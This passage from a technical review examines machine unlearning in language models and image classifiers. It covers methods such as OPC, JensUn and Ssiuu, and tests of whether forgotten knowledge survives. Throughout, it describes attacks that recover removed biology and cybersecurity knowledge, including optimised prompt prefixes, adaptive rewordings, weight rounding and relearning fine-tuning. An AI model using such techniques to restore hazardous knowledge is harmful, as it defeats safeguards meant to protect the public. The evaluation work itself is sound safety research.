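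Prompts can carry information too. In one attack, an optimiser searches for 100 tokens to put in front of every question, using fewer than ten examples. With these tokens, an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues count 2 bits for each four-option answer, so 55% of the answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so the prefix can hold about 1,500 bits and could, in principle, contain the answers.

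This count understates the margin. Answering a fraction p of four-option questions correctly requires a minimum of 2 − H(p) − (1 − p)·log₂ 3 bits per question, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For p = 0.55, this minimum is about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in all, which is a quarter of what the prefix can hold.

The prefix has room for the answers, but it could contain them only if the attack supplied them. Ten examples supply at most 20 bits about which options are correct. The attack could also draw on the original model, which contains the answers, because it pushes the unlearned model's activations towards the original's.

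Feng and colleagues show that a prefix optimised on one model may transfer to another. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Part of the gain could come from better handling of multiple-choice questions in general. Measuring that part would require a prefix optimised on a copy that had not been trained on the test.

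The result also depends on the task. With an optimised prefix, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar split, especially on NPO models. These models regained their accuracy at choosing letters, but not when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Shone and Dunlap found the opposite pattern, with low letter scores but well-preserved rankings of the answers. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice scores may hide how a model behaves when it writes freely.

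Models needed fewer fine-tuning examples to relearn when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who knows the developer's unlearning method has an advantage.

Feng and colleagues propose that a test should put as little information as possible into the model and cover the ways people will use it. They want testers to state and limit an "injection budget" and to report leakage for every combination of method and format. They also recommend tests of memorisation, one of which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio strongly suggests that the text is in the weights, but a low ratio is inconclusive.

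### Which recovery results survive

The objection about tasks limits what a recovery means, but recovering the information in one format still shows that it is present in the model, provided the test did not supply it.

Recovered accuracy proves that the knowledge remained only if the test could not have supplied it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on five examples from the retain set. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples cannot teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have remained in the model. The optimised prefix does not count as proof, because it was partly optimised using the original model.

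Deeb and Roger's 88% recovery rate mostly holds up. Their fine-tuning set was slightly larger than the largest one with which Feng and colleagues found spurious gains, and the birthday questions rule out such gains only for questions without regularities. But the recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original model after the same fine-tuning. If the original scored 60%, regularities alone would have to raise a model without the knowledge to 52.8% to produce a recovery rate of 88%. Fine-tuning on the answer options with the questions removed could test whether they do.

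Arditi and Chughtai's test, which removes a direction from the activations of a model unlearned with RMU, meets the same standard. Resetting neurons to their original weights gives weaker evidence, and a linear map for an image classifier counts as evidence only where it outperforms the retrained model.

### A retrained model depends on the order of training

A retrained control is rarely available for large language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining computationally infeasible at that scale. The control is also hard to define, because developers train language models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of the stages affects what unlearning does.

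They prove this for linear regression with more parameters than data. Train one model on dataset 1 and then dataset 2, and another in the reverse order, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. Both then unlearn k examples by gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size η. If X holds the inputs and y the targets, each step adds η·(2/k)·Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to the weights θ. The targets are the same for both models, so they cancel in the difference, which after t steps is

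Δ_t = (I + (2η/k)·XᵀX)^t Δ₀.

Any part of Δ₀ that lies along the forget examples grows exponentially. If it grows by 5% per step, it is 131 times as large after a hundred steps. The two models' predictions therefore move apart, and at most one of the two models can stay close to any single retrained model.

The theorem alone is weaker evidence about training order than it seems. Squared error has no upper limit, so enough gradient ascent would drive even one model away from any fixed target. The experiments matter more because they show differences within a few steps.

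Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of data, one after another: instructions, invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied the position of the refusals in this sequence, then unlearned them with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had only just learned the refusals. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

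Training order can also determine whether forgetting is superficial, even when the algorithm and data stay the same. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned two wordings of the same unwanted answer, and Yu and colleagues unlearned one of them. Only that wording became less likely with four of the six training orders, while both became less likely with the other two.

Yu and colleagues limit their claim to methods that use only gradients from the forget set, so it does not cover gradient difference and RMU, which add a retain term. The theorem also does not rule out a better control, which is to retrain through the same stages in the same order, leaving out only the forget set. The same choice arises when a method trains a network to imitate an ideal model. A tester who does not know the order would have to retrain in several orders and compare the unlearned model with all the retrained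 models.

### Adaptive questions about invented authors

TOFU avoids some of these difficulties because the authors it describes are fictional and a model can learn about them in one short training stage. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU to compare standard scores with adaptive questioning. The researchers work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

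The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors, then made it forget two of them, who were the subject of 40 questions. "Forget quality" measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on those questions resembles that of a model trained only on the other authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model rated how much of the answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. AltPO in the table is a variant of NPO that also rewards plausible false answers.

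| Method | Forget quality | Leakage under adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Some of the facts targeted for unlearning certainly survived, because two models produced details that nobody could guess. An AltPO model output the name of the French literary prize that one author had won, and an NPO model reproduced a long sentence about the other author's parents word for word.

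The percentages are much less certain. They are measured against the model before unlearning. A model that had never learned about the two authors would be a more informative baseline, because it would also "leak" some answers. Gupta and colleagues' main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is a reasonable guess from the name.

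The rating model also makes mistakes. A human annotator agreed with it in seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, the model counted a false answer as a leak. One of those answers invented occupations for an author's parents, and the model rated it 0.739.

Even lightly reworded questions produced leakage of 77.5% to 82.5%. The study's results don't show whether a model trained without data about the two authors would score far lower or nearly as high. If it would score far lower, forget quality is a poor measure of resemblance to that model; otherwise, most of the leakage is guesswork or lenient rating.

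When questions were translated into seven other languages, the models leaked the knowledge in only 2.95% of cases, but the researchers scored these answers by word overlap instead of with the rating model. If the models answered in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, word overlap would miss most correct answers. The leakage rate was exactly zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

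If a prompt recovers the knowledge, the weights still contain it and someone can reach it through the model's ordinary input. The same prompt could work whether unlearning added a vector, lowered a bias or spread changes across many layers, so its success doesn't show how unlearning changed the weights. If prompts fail, fine-tuning may still recover the knowledge.

### Tests in order of cost

A clear recovery at any stage, measured against the right control, rules out removal, so it makes sense to start with the easiest test and continue only if the knowledge doesn't come back. Rounding the weights is an especially clean early test because it adds no data. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which rounding to 4 bits, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware, recovered a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge.

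| Test | What it requires | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions in several formats, with several written answers to each | Questions and answers | The answer options without the question |
| Round the weights to 4 bits | Weights | The original model, rounded in the same way |
| Remove a direction from the activations | Activations, often the original model | Random directions |
| Ask adaptive questions | A model to write them, and people to check the ratings | A model that never learned the facts |
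| Fine-tune on some facts and test on independent ones | Independent facts and about a dozen training runs | The same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the facts |
| Compare with retrained models | Retraining with several seeds and, if the order is unknown, several orders | The spread among the retrained models |

Full retraining is realistic only for small models. For a larger one, a developer could add invented facts early in training, continue with the later stages and then unlearn the facts. A second model, trained through the same stages without those facts, would serve as the control. This would also avoid the situation in most TOFU experiments, where the model has to forget facts it has only just learned.

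## One-Point Contraction and JensUn: a fixed target for forget data

One-Point Contraction (OPC) and JensUn set a fixed target for the model's outputs on forget examples. Gradient ascent does not specify where those examples should end up, and its objective has no minimum. OPC moves an image classifier's logits towards zero, and JensUn trains a language model to answer "No idea". RMU also has a fixed target, but it is a random point in the network's internal activations.

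### The One-Point Contraction loss

With z(x) for the logits on image x, Jung and colleagues minimise

L_OPC = E_{D_r}[ CE(z(x), y) ] + λ·E_{D_f} ‖z(x)‖.

The forget term has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when every logit on every forget image is zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits z is z/‖z‖, which has length 1 however short z is. Unlike NPO's gradient, it therefore doesn't fade as training approaches its target.

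Jung and colleagues give two reasons for choosing zero. They argue that a single point and its immediate surroundings can hold little information. They also note that networks tend to produce short feature vectors for images unlike their training data. Their retrained networks also produced shorter features and less confident predictions for the forgotten classes than for the retained ones.

A theorem links short logits to uncertainty. If the logits for C classes form a vector of length at most r, the entropy of the prediction is at least

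log(e^v + C − 1) − v·e^v / (e^v + C − 1), where v = r·√(C/(C − 1)).

The bound comes from the most confident prediction that a logit vector of length r allows. Adding the same number to every logit leaves softmax unchanged, so the entries of the most confident vector sum to zero. Confidence is highest when one logit is positive and the others are equal and negative, with a gap of v between the top logit and the rest. With ten classes and r = 1, the entropy is at least 2.22, compared with a maximum of 2.30, and no class can have a probability above 0.24. At r = 0.1, the top probability is at most 0.11.

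But the theorem has the same weakness as the entropy loss, because it limits the model's confidence but not its ranking of the classes. In the three-class example, multiplying the head by 0.01 lowers OPC's forget term from 4.12 to 0.04, yet the forgotten class still ranks first.

### Do the shrunken features still carry the class?

The argument about limited room has a similar gap. A scaled-down copy of any arrangement of points fits into a smaller ball, so shrinking destroys information only if there is noise that does not shrink with the points.

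The loss also acts on the logits, although the aim is to contract the features. Jung and colleagues reason that contracting either should work, because the head can lengthen a vector only by a limited factor. This limit ensures that short features produce short logits, but long features can produce short logits too. ResNet-18 has 512 features and ten logits, so at least 502 independent directions in the features have no effect on the logits. Jung and colleagues' own head-only solution, which aimed for zero logits on forget images and left every feature unchanged, confirms that the logits can be contracted without contracting the features.

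The loophole can exist without training using it. The table shows three accuracies in percent: accuracy on the forgotten training images after the linear map back to the original model's features, accuracy on the same images after fitting a new head, and ordinary test accuracy on the retained classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, linear map | CIFAR-10, new head | CIFAR-10, retained | SVHN, linear map | SVHN, new head | SVHN, retained |
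|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 91.1 |
| Retrained | 70.3 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| OPC | 45.0 | 33.3 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 47.2 | 94.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 87.5 | 86.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| SCRUB | 89.4 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 89.1 |

OPC scores far below the retrained model in all four recovery tests, and it lowers retained accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on SVHN.

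The new head could apparently tell that an image belonged to a forgotten class, but not which one. If it gave all the forgotten-class images the same one of the three labels, it would score 33.3% on CIFAR-10, where the three classes are equally large. On SVHN, it would score 47.2% by always answering 1, because 13,861 of the 29,394 training images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 show a 1. Both numbers match the new head's scores in the table. The linear map did somewhat better than a single label would, so a little information about the class remained.

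Normalising the features gives short and long vectors the same length, so it is the obvious way to undo a contraction. This matters for these tests because a least-squares fit otherwise largely ignores very short vectors. Matching their targets would take large weights, which would spoil the predictions for any retained image whose feature vector points partly in the same direction.

Jung and colleagues did normalise the features when they fitted the new head on CIFAR-10, though for a different reason. Without normalisation, some models, including the retrained one, lost accuracy on the retained classes. If "normalised" means they divided each vector by its length, this reversed the shrinkage, and the new head still could not separate airplanes from cars and birds. They did not normalise the features for the new head on SVHN or for the linear map on either dataset.

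Centred kernel alignment, which compares two networks' features on the same images, provides further evidence. It equals 1 if one set of features is a rescaled or rotated copy of the other. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, Jung and colleagues measured a similarity to the original features of 0.10 for OPC, 0.54 for the retrained model and 0.62 to 0.90 for the other methods. If OPC had shrunk all forget features by a common factor, its score would have been 1. But the measure gives most weight to the longest vectors, so it might not detect whether each image's vector kept its direction but shrank by a different amount.

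The same measure can mislead when applied to logits. Bad Teacher, a method that trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on forget data, had a similarity of 0.04 on the logits and 0.70 on the features. The linear map restored its accuracy on the forgotten classes to 99.3%.

OPC therefore seems to have changed the features much more than its loss required. One possible reason is that a trained classifier keeps most of its class information in the directions that the head uses, as in the idealised network with equal angles, so changing the features to move the logits disturbs that information. Longer training may also have contributed. OPC ran for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, while the other methods ran for 3 to 20. It took 1,019 seconds, which was longer than any of the other methods and 29% of the time retraining took. Jung and colleagues explain that more epochs tended to harm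 the other methods' retained accuracy but improved OPC's.

The contraction was less complete on Tiny-ImageNet, where a vision transformer had to forget 20 of 200 classes. Giving every forgotten image the same label would score 5% if the classes are equally large, but OPC scored 33.0% after the linear map and 31.8% with a new head, so its features evidently still distinguished many of the forgotten classes. After the linear map, the retrained model reached 71.0% and the other methods 80.5% to 92.3%. OPC's accuracy on retained test images fell from 83.7% to 81.1%. The weight λ was 0.05 here, compared with 0.7 on the smaller datasets, which could partly explain the weaker contraction.

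The trained OPC models resist reversal by linear maps of their final features. The loss does not guarantee this resistance, because changing only the head can also satisfy the loss. Jung and colleagues did not test earlier layers, where the class might still be readable, and they did not fine-tune the whole network, which is the usual relearning test.

OPC was the only method that consistently resisted attempts to rebuild forgotten images from gradients. This is weak evidence of removal, partly because the attacker received the true gradients. It is also weak because short features give the attack little signal, whether or not their direction still encodes the class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a row of the head is the feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so short features make that part of the gradient small. The jailbreak search on RMU models failed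 for a similar reason.

### Aiming for failure instead of resemblance

Jung and colleagues aim to eliminate all information about the forget set from the features, which they describe as a stricter goal than matching a retrained model. They continue training after forget accuracy drops below the retrained model's.

When the forget data is a whole class, this may be what a developer wants. A network retrained without the class can still learn it quickly, and a developer who considers the ability itself dangerous might prefer a model that cannot.

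A fixed target defeats the purpose when the forget data are individual records. In one experiment, the forget set was a random tenth of SVHN's training images. A model retrained without them still classified 92.9% of them correctly, while OPC classified only 7.5% of them correctly but 92.6% of the test images. A model can only fail so selectively if its weights contain something that distinguishes the forgotten images from other pictures of the same digits. Someone who could query the model could then work out which images the developer had removed. On Jung and colleagues' membership measure, OPC scored 1.000 and the retrained model 0.154. They count a higher score as more successful unlearning, but here it shows how easily the forgotten images can be identified.

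The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the OPC model classified 84.2% of the removed images correctly and the retrained model 90.8%. Test accuracy also fell more, from 94.5% to 90.9%, close to the retrained model's 90.5%.

### JensUn's two terms

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use a fixed target for language models. Their method, JensUn, measures the distance between two probability distributions P and Q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

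JSD(P‖Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). For each forget question, the target is a fixed string, by default "No idea". The forget term adds up, over the tokens of that string, the divergence between the model's prediction and a distribution that puts all its probability on the target token. The retain term is the divergence between the model's predictions on retain text and those of the original model.

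Writing out the forget term for one token shows that it depends on a single number, the probability p of the target token:

log 2 + ½·[ p log p − (1 + p) log(1 + p) ].

This is log 2, or about 0.69, when p is 0, and zero when p is 1, so the loss is bounded above and below. Cross-entropy with the same target is also bounded below, but it could start very high, because a model that knows the answer is unlikely to say "No idea". The gradient with respect to the target token's logit can be as large as 1 for cross-entropy, but never exceeds about 0.15 for the divergence.

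The retain term is also at most log 2 per token. It starts at zero, because the model is still identical to the original, and grows only as their predictions diverge. Neither term can overwhelm the other by growing without limit. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens to NPO in long runs, because the retain loss they pair with it has no upper bound.

### A stricter test of forgetting

Singh and colleagues created the Lesser-Known Facts dataset, with 100 forget and 400 retain questions on five historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas. A model must have learned these facts in pretraining, unlike the facts in TOFU. None of the questions are yes-or-no, and their answers are hard to guess.

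A language model judges whether each response is correct, because word overlap agreed poorly with human ratings. The researchers ask each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three examples from the retain set, and count a fact as forgotten only if every attempt fails. Compared with asking once, this raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by up to 29 points for unlearned models.

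On this measure, JensUn lowered forget accuracy from 76% to 0%, compared with 2% for gradient difference, 6% for NPO and 19% for RMU. JensUn's accuracy on the retain questions barely changed (52.6% to 52.3%), while NPO's fell to 16%.

The results were more mixed on RWKU, a benchmark in which Phi-3 Mini had to forget ten famous people. JensUn reduced accuracy on direct questions about them from 78.6% to 6.1%, while gradient difference reduced it to 22.1%. But JensUn also reduced accuracy on related questions that the model should still answer, from 60.8% to 42.4%. The retain text used in training differed from these questions, and a retain loss protects other knowledge only to the extent that its effect generalises beyond the training examples.

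### Relearning after longer training

Singh and colleagues tested whether the facts would come back by fine-tuning the unlearned Llama models for 600 steps on text that overlapped with neither the forget set nor the retain set. The table shows forget accuracy, in percent, before and after this fine-tuning. The win rate, measured before the fine-tuning, compares the unlearned model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means they were equally good.

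| Unlearning steps | JensUn | Win rate | Gradient difference | Win rate | NPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 → 27 | 0.44 | 2 → 51 | 0.18 | 6 → 8 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1 → 24 | 0.44 | 1 → 48 | 0.15 | 10 → 17 | 0.25 |
| 600 | 1 → 19 | 0.45 | 1 → 31 | 0.10 | 16 → 19 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 → 14 | 0.46 | 0 → 1 | 0.03 | 14 → 24 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 1 → 8 | 0.39 | 0 → 0 | 0.03 | 10 → 26 | 0.15 |

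After 200 steps, JensUn had a perfect forgetting score, yet fine-tuning on unrelated text brought back answers to 27 of the 100 questions. That text contained none of these facts, so most of them must have survived in the weights. NPO recovered less at this point, but it had already damaged the model's answers. JensUn's forget accuracy is practically the same at 200 and 2,000 steps, so only the relearning test shows a difference between the two models.

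Gradient difference shows no recovery after 2,000 steps, but the model's win rate is 0.03, so it can hardly answer anything. JensUn's low recovery is more informative because the model still works. Steadier training matters here mainly because it lets unlearning run ten times as long without ruining the model.

Singh and colleagues take the results to suggest more effective removal, and hypothesise that a model further from its pretrained state is harder to bring back. The results could also mean that longer unlearning builds a stronger suppression mechanism, which takes longer to undo. In that case, 600 steps of fine-tuning would reverse less of the suppression after 2,000 steps of unlearning than after 200, even if every fact were still there. Continuing the fine-tuning until accuracy stopped rising would help to separate the two explanations, as would Deeb and Roger's test with held-out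 facts.

Unrelated text is also a fairly weak attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several mixtures of relearning data and finds that indirect data recovers little, while a combination of forget and retain data recovers the most. With enough epochs on that combination, the knowledge returns under every unlearning method the paper tests. Some of this recovery is new learning, since the forget data contains the answers. The paper also points out that an attack that recovers nothing from any model provides no evidence about robustness. Singh and colleagues' attack avoids this problem, since it raised forget accuracy from 23% to 57% in a model trained for 200 steps with a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

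### What a loss on outputs can exclude

If a model produced exactly the same logits for every forget input, no operation on those logits could recover an answer, including flipping signs, rescaling or adding constants. OPC's target has this property, but only when the logits are exactly zero.

JensUn's forget term depends only on the probability of the target token, so it does not constrain how the model divides the remaining probability. Some probability always remains, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the correct first token of an answer has a probability of 0.9 and the target token, "No", has 0.0001 (illustrative numbers). Adding 20 to the logit of "No" raises its probability to 0.99998 and brings the loss for that token almost to zero. The probability ratios among the other tokens do not change, so the correct token still ranks first among them,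 and preventing the model from outputting "No" would bring the answer back.

The retain term requires such a change to be specific to forget questions, but LUNAR's detector and added vector show how a small edit could achieve that. The retain examples that Singh and colleagues put in the prompt partly counteract a simple refusal, because they show the model answering questions. Comparing the probabilities of several possible answers, as Shone and Dunlap did, would test for such a refusal directly.

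A loss on outputs has even less control over earlier layers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs while its internal features on the forget data differ from the retrained model's by a constant shift. The paper calls this theorem modest, and a constant shift need not carry any forgotten knowledge. OPC's head-only solution is more worrying because it keeps all of the original features.

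Penalising the length of the features instead of the logits would prevent the network from meeting the target by changing only its head, but the network could still meet it by changing only the layer before the head.

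## Ssiuu: a penalty on neurons that learn to suppress

Setting a fixed target for the outputs or the features does not determine how the network reaches it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to prevent one way of reaching it. They argue that common unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which lower the probability of the target answer while the neurons that supported the answer continue to support it. The amplified neurons in the public cybersecurity checkpoints fit this description.

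Suppose two neurons add +3 and +1 to an answer's score, and unlearning has to bring the total from 4 to 0. Training can reduce both contributions to zero, or it can leave them unchanged and make a third neuron contribute −4, which produces the same output. If later fine-tuning halves that −4, the total rises to 2. If training had instead removed the +3 and the +1, there would be no suppressing neuron to weaken.

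### Tracking support and suppression

Yang and colleagues score the contribution of neuron i at token k as

A_{i,k} = h_{i,k} · ∂P(y|x)/∂h_{i,k},

where h is the neuron's activation, x the question and y the answer to forget. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it suppresses it. "Neuron" here covers every single number that an attention or MLP matrix outputs, including the queries and keys with which attention decides which tokens to read from.

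They then compare each neuron before and after unlearning, averaging over the forget set:

D⁺_i = mean[ max_k A_{i,k}(before) − max_k A_{i,k}(after) ],
D⁻_i = mean[ min_k A_{i,k}(before) − min_k A_{i,k}(after) ].

D⁺ measures how much support a neuron loses, and D⁻ measures how much its suppression grows. A change in the opposite direction counts as zero. If a supporter turns into a suppressor, only the support it lost counts toward D⁺. In the example, erasure gives D⁺ values of 3 and 1 and leaves D⁻ at zero, while the new suppressor gives a D⁻ of 4 and leaves D⁺ at zero.

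Yang and colleagues studied language models that had unlearned facts about celebrities, adding up D⁻ and D⁺ over the 100 most changed neurons for each. D⁻ was considerably larger than D⁺ for most methods. With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The suppression appeared mainly in the queries and keys, where they think it cuts the connections between tokens.

The score also depends on the model's confidence, which can make erasure look like suppression. For a one-token answer, the derivative of the probability P with respect to the answer's logit is P(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.5 and tiny when the model is nearly certain. Suppose there are two possible answers, the wrong one's logit is fixed at zero, and one neuron contributes +5 to the right answer's logit while another contributes −1. P is then 0.98, and the neurons' scores are 0.088 and −0.018. If unlearning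 erases four-fifths of the first neuron's contribution, leaving +1 and −1, P falls to 0.5 and the scores become 0.25 and −0.25. D⁺ is then zero and D⁻ is 0.23, so the measure indicates a new suppressor and no erasure, even though the only change was erasure.

Yang and colleagues found that positive scores grew along with negative ones after unlearning with gradient difference, and they describe this as competition between the two directions. A drop in the model's confidence could produce the same pattern. Scoring contributions to the logit instead of the probability would remove this problem, and switching off the supposed suppressors would test whether they hide the answers, but the paper reports doing neither.

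Its other evidence for hiding does not rely on these scores. The researchers read predictions from the middle layers by passing the activations through the model's word embeddings, then compared the correct answer's probability with that of a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answer was the more probable of the two only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, compared with 50% by chance. As with Deeb and Roger's two-way questions, a score that far below chance means the layers still carry information about the answer.

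### The Ssiuu loss

Ssiuu (short for Suppressing Spurious Unlearning Neurons for Robust Unlearning) adds a penalty to gradient difference. At training step t, the loss is

L_GD(θ_t) + λ · Σ_{i∈I⁻} [ A_i(θ_t) − A_i(θ_{t−1}) ]².

L_GD raises the loss on forget data and lowers it on retain data, as before. A_i is now the contribution of a single weight φ_i, calculated as φ_i · ∂P/∂φ_i and summed over a batch of forget examples. I⁻ is the set of weights whose contribution is currently negative, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The previous step's scores are treated as constants. Since A contains a derivative, training needs second derivatives, but the required product takes about as much computation as another gradient.

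The penalty applies to any change since the last step in the contribution of a weight that now counts against the answer. If each contribution in the example is treated as the score of a single weight, a new −4 that appears in one step incurs a penalty of 16λ. Reducing +3 and +1 to zero incurs none, because those weights are never in I⁻. The penalty also discourages weakening an existing suppressor, which Yang and colleagues want because the original negative contributions may matter for understanding language.

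### What came back after retraining

The main test used FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. The goal was to make Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B forget the answers to 5% of the questions, about 33. Unlearning stopped once the model's accuracy on three-option versions of these questions fell to 33%, the level of guessing.

The researchers then tried to bring the answers back in two ways. In the "harmful" attack, they fine-tuned the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the "benign" attack, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They used only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so every method starts at 0%. The table gives the highest percentage accuracy reached during fine-tuning. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, and KLUE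 applies gradient difference to a selected tenth of the MLP neurons.

| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
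| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| Ssiuu | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

Gradient difference is the most useful comparison because Ssiuu is the same method plus the penalty. On Llama, the penalty cut recovery from 48.1% to 14.8% with the smaller attack and from 54.8% to 14.3% with the larger one. Accuracy on other celebrity questions was also higher with the penalty, at 84.7% compared with 81.0% for gradient difference. It was 89.2% before unlearning.

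The test uses few questions, though. If the model gets a third of 33 questions right by luck, about 22 remain. The smaller attack then trains on two or three of them and tests on about twenty, so each test question is worth about five points. Ssiuu beats NPO on Llama under this attack by less than one question.

A model that had lost the facts and guessed at random would get a third of the three-option questions right. None of the Llama models exceeded that after training on Alpaca, so that column has no clear evidence of recovered knowledge for any method. Recovery to 60% or 70% after training on a handful of other facts is strong evidence that gradient ascent and RMU left the knowledge in place. Ssiuu's 14% is harder to interpret because it is below what guessing would give. The fine-tuning changed few of the model's wrong answers, which could happen whether or not the facts were still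 in the weights. Deeb and Roger's attack, with 628 facts to train on, would be a much harder test.

Yang and colleagues also measured recovery while choosing λ. At 0.0001, the FaithUn model remained highly vulnerable. At 0.01, it began to lose accuracy on unrelated questions, so they settled on 0.001. They later ranked the methods using the same attacks they had used to choose λ, which somewhat favors Ssiuu.

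On TOFU, where the model had to forget 1% of the questions, Ssiuu again held up best against the harmful attack, although the order of the other methods changed. The attack raised word overlap with the forgotten answers from 17.8 to 31.8 for Ssiuu and from 18.7 to 43.7 for KLUE, the next best method. The overlap was 90.4 before unlearning. Training on Alpaca left the overlap between 20 and 27 for every method, close to the 19.7 that the researchers got by pairing questions with the wrong answers.

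Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a second group, have since tested Ssiuu on WMDP in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fifth of the forget text. This raised accuracy on the biology questions from 37.6% to 52.4% when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, but only from 33.5% to 35.2% when it was Ssiuu. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 59.6% with gradient ascent and from 33.2% to 35.6% with Ssiuu. The models had to choose a letter, so these scores could still miss answers that ranking the full texts would reveal.

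Li, Li and colleagues' own method replaces the penalty with a mask that shrinks updates to about a twentieth for any weight whose contribution is zero or negative. In a related experiment on refusing harmful requests, a Qwen model refused 88.6% of them after retraining with this mask and 81.2% without it. Before retraining, the rates were 91.0% and 90.5%. This supports the idea that suppressors are what retraining breaks, at least for refusals.

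### Earlier attempts to erase instead of drown out

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) also worried that unlearning might mask a capability by amplifying something else. They tried three ways to make training favor erasure, and list all three as failed methods.

One variant blocked every update that would increase a weight's magnitude. Sondej and colleagues doubt that small weights have much to do with erasure, since a freshly initialised network has many non-zero weights but no capabilities. Another variant blocked updates that would increase the activation immediately after a weight. They don't judge this variant separately.

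They were more positive about the selective logit loss. Cross-entropy on a forget example rises when the correct token's logit falls, but also when some other token that already scores highly rises further. The selective loss drops the softmax and pushes down the correct token's logit relative to the average of all V logits:

z_y − (1/V) Σ_j z_j.

(The paper prints a sum, but its explanation describes an average, and only with an average does the loss stay the same when every logit shifts equally.) With a large vocabulary, raising one rival token's logit now barely improves the loss. Sondej and colleagues found that this loss sometimes beat cross-entropy and entropy losses but was unreliable across datasets. Their *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* likewise says that it "actually helps sometimes".

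The example of +3 and +1 suggests why this was not enough. The selective loss only rules out suppression through rival tokens, so adding a new −4 to the correct token's logit satisfies it exactly as well as erasing the two supporters. Blocking weights from growing has a different flaw, because you can't tell a weight's effect on the answer from its size. If a neuron receives +5 through one weight and −5 through another, shrinking the first weight until it contributes +1 turns a neutral neuron into a suppressor of −4. And switching off a supporting neuron may require some negative weight to grow.

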